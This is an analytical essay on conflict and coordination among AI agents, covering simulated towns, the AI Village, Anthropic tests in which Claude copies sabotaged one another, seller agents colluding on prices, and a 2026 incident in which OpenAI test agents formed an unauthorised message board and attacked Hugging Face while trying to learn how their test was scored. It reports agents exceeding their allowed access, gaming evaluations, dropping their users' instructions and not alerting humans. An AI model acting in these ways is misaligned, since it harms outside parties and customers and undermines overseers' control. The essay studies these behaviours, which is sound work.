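Kade retaliated only against the agent that had burned its home, so its retaliation doesn't show a feud between Claude and Gemini agents. The third Gemini agent committed just three violations, even though its role called for conflict. Each agent's prompt named the model it ran on, but the list of residents gave the others' names, locations and wealth, not their models. The agents therefore lacked the ready-made labels that split groups in the voting experiments.

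Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. In Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), Akkil says that an agent that gets a hug tends to hug others within an hour, and that crime spreads the same way. This resembles the conformity that Chen found in agents dividing points.

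The comparison is weak, though. The mixed town had only three Grok agents, and their roles may have made them less violent than the average of all ten. Their neighbours included Flora and Mira, the two worst offenders. Grok agents in their own town may also have kept provoking one another, which gave each more to retaliate against.

### The AI Village

The AI Village is less artificial because its agents work on the real internet. The non-profit AI Digest runs it with models from several companies. Tekofsky explains in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the agents can send emails, build websites, post on social media and coordinate with one another. Their goals are open-ended, such as raising money for charity.

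By June 2026 the village had 15 agents and had been running for 435 days. According to Shaastra, the agents were mostly cooperative, though researchers had also seen frustration and deception. When a GPT agent struggled to advance in a video game the agents had built and were testing, a DeepSeek agent put itself in charge and impatiently demanded a status report every 30 seconds.

That behavior is bossy but not factional. It is also weak evidence that agents will live together peacefully. Adam Binksmith, a co-founder of AI Digest, says the village is not a controlled experiment, and agents raising money for charity have little reason to rob one another.

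### Sabotage between copies

Agents fought much harder when their instructions were incompatible. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test inspired by behaviour the company had seen in real use. Three copies of a Claude model each had orders to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed.

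Each agent was only following an instruction much like its rivals', but with every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging one another. They locked rivals out of their accounts, shut down their programs and disguised their own code as someone else's.

Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model. In most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two of the older models, either one agent shut the others out or the conflict didn't end. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. The agents often apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide. Some Mythos agents locked their rivals out before making peace, so greater ability didn't simply make them gentler.

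This is good evidence for the structural explanation, at least for conflict between individuals. The agents were copies of one model, had no group labels and wanted something they couldn't all have. They also mistook one another's motives, which made the conflict worse. But the different outcomes across models show that dispositions affected how the conflict ended.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled which language to use by holding a contest to see which performed best. This resembles the lottery for a berth, where the loser had a reason to ignore the result and fight. Here the losers gave way, even though that meant abandoning their users' instructions. One reason may be that the agents themselves lost nothing by conceding. An agent that cared more about its owner's interests might have kept fighting. The contest wasn't entirely neutral, because the agent using Rust looked for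 measures that seemed fair but would favour Rust.

Newer models sometimes avoided conflict by working separately. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a fantasy game, the older models produced a lot of conflicting work and abandoned it. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview combined most of their work, largely because each agent worked in its own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents shared files extensively and still combined most of their work.

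### Agreement can also cause harm

Anthropic found other failures that involved no quarrel:

- **Conformity.** In one early version of the game project, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their part of the work. In another experiment, agents flooded a shared system with 2.4 million job requests, of which it accepted 117.
- **Misplaced trust.** Agents often believed an unreliable source, or followed a majority when one member had the decisive facts. Groups of four agents running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, and groups on other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.
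- **Collusion.** Agents competing as sellers agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching public listings.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to one another adopted the same strategy and all defected at the same time. Hofstadter argued that players bound to choose alike should cooperate. These agents chose alike and still got the worse outcome, so similarity alone isn't enough to secure peace.

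The colluding sellers came closer to forming an alliance, since they acted together at their customers' expense. But every seller joined, so there was no faction among them.

### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

A much larger alliance formed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on computer-security tasks. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that one agent had set up an unauthorised message board, which about 1,200 agents used. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

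No person had assigned the attack, and agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they hoped to find out how the test was scored so that they could pass anyway. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 gave learning about the scoring as a reason, while 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. An AI system produced these counts by reading the records, and the investigators had little time to check the counts.

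The group soon had coordinators. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some of the agents who received them passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to that coordinator. Agents also claimed jobs, asked others to hold off on shared files and invited vetoes. When one asked whether it could email a researcher for access to some data, another vetoed this on ethical grounds, and the first agent accepted.

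These arrangements sometimes failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody replied. Another had asked for some shared work to be left alone, found that someone had changed it anyway, and suspected recklessness or malice. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began signing messages so that others could check who had sent them. Wijk and colleagues describe these as coordination problems and don't report rival groups.

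### A faction, a crowd or copies

The group was a coalition that attacked an outsider its members had no quarrel with. It wasn't a faction, because its members weren't siding with one another against the other agents in the test. Any agent that found the message board could join, and those on it weren't competing with the thousands that never found it.

The agents also had much the same goal. One agent's success took nothing from another's, and a trick that worked for one might work for all. Unlike the firms competing for crane hours, they therefore had no reason to exclude anyone.

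Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free-riding overall, even though a common goal still leaves an incentive to let others do the work. Some agents volunteered to run experiments that could ruin their own chances but would give the rest useful information. Many of them had little to lose, because they were close to the end of their allotted time or thought they had already spoiled their chances. But one agreed to end its run with a very large budget left, after others urged it to. Another had invented one kind of experiment but cancelled its own because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

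The agents' similarity probably helped. About 95% were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, as one would expect if copies facing the same situation reasoned alike. Their similarity can't explain how they divided up hundreds of jobs, though, since that took messages and assignments.

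Training may also have contributed. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so their helpfulness could have been a habit that carried over to a setting where nobody wanted it.

The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can form a large coalition without any human planning it. The investigators had records of just over 90% of the activity on the board in the period they studied. Their findings are less reliable on whether smaller groups clashed, because AI systems did most of the reading and the investigators had little time for the results on team structures.

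The incident also gives some support to the worry that AI agents might side with one another over people. A search of the records found between three and six agents that considered warning a human about what was happening, and none that warned one. But most of the agents were trying to pass a test, and they rarely reasoned about hiding from people.

### Why the lack of group warfare says little

None of these reports describes sustained violence between rival groups of deployed AI agents. The worst fighting was between individuals, and the largest group had no rival.

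This would be weak evidence of peacefulness even if the agents had been free to fight, because violence between human groups is also rare in any given place and year. If groups of AI agents fought as rarely as the neighbouring African groups that Fearon and Laitin counted, we would expect only one case among 100 pairs of groups over 20 years. These projects lasted from a few hours to little more than a year, and few of them contained separate groups.

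The agents also had very little of their own to fight over. In the fuel depot example, A attacked because the winner would keep the depot, but the agents on the message board could keep nothing once their runs ended. Early on 12 July, a large share of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside their control shut them down. A coalition whose members may suddenly stop running has little reason to seize territory or to fear a rival's growth next year.

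Owners usually hold the money, hardware and accounts that their agents use. They can also end a dispute by switching off one side, so agents have something like the outside enforcer that the shipping firms lacked. If an agent sabotaged a rival on its owner's orders, people might record it as a crime by the owner rather than a fight between agents.

This could change if agents controlled computing power or money for months at a time and could defend it against one another. Anthropic's three copies, which had only one piece of software to fight over and the power to lock each other out, were sabotaging one another within hours.
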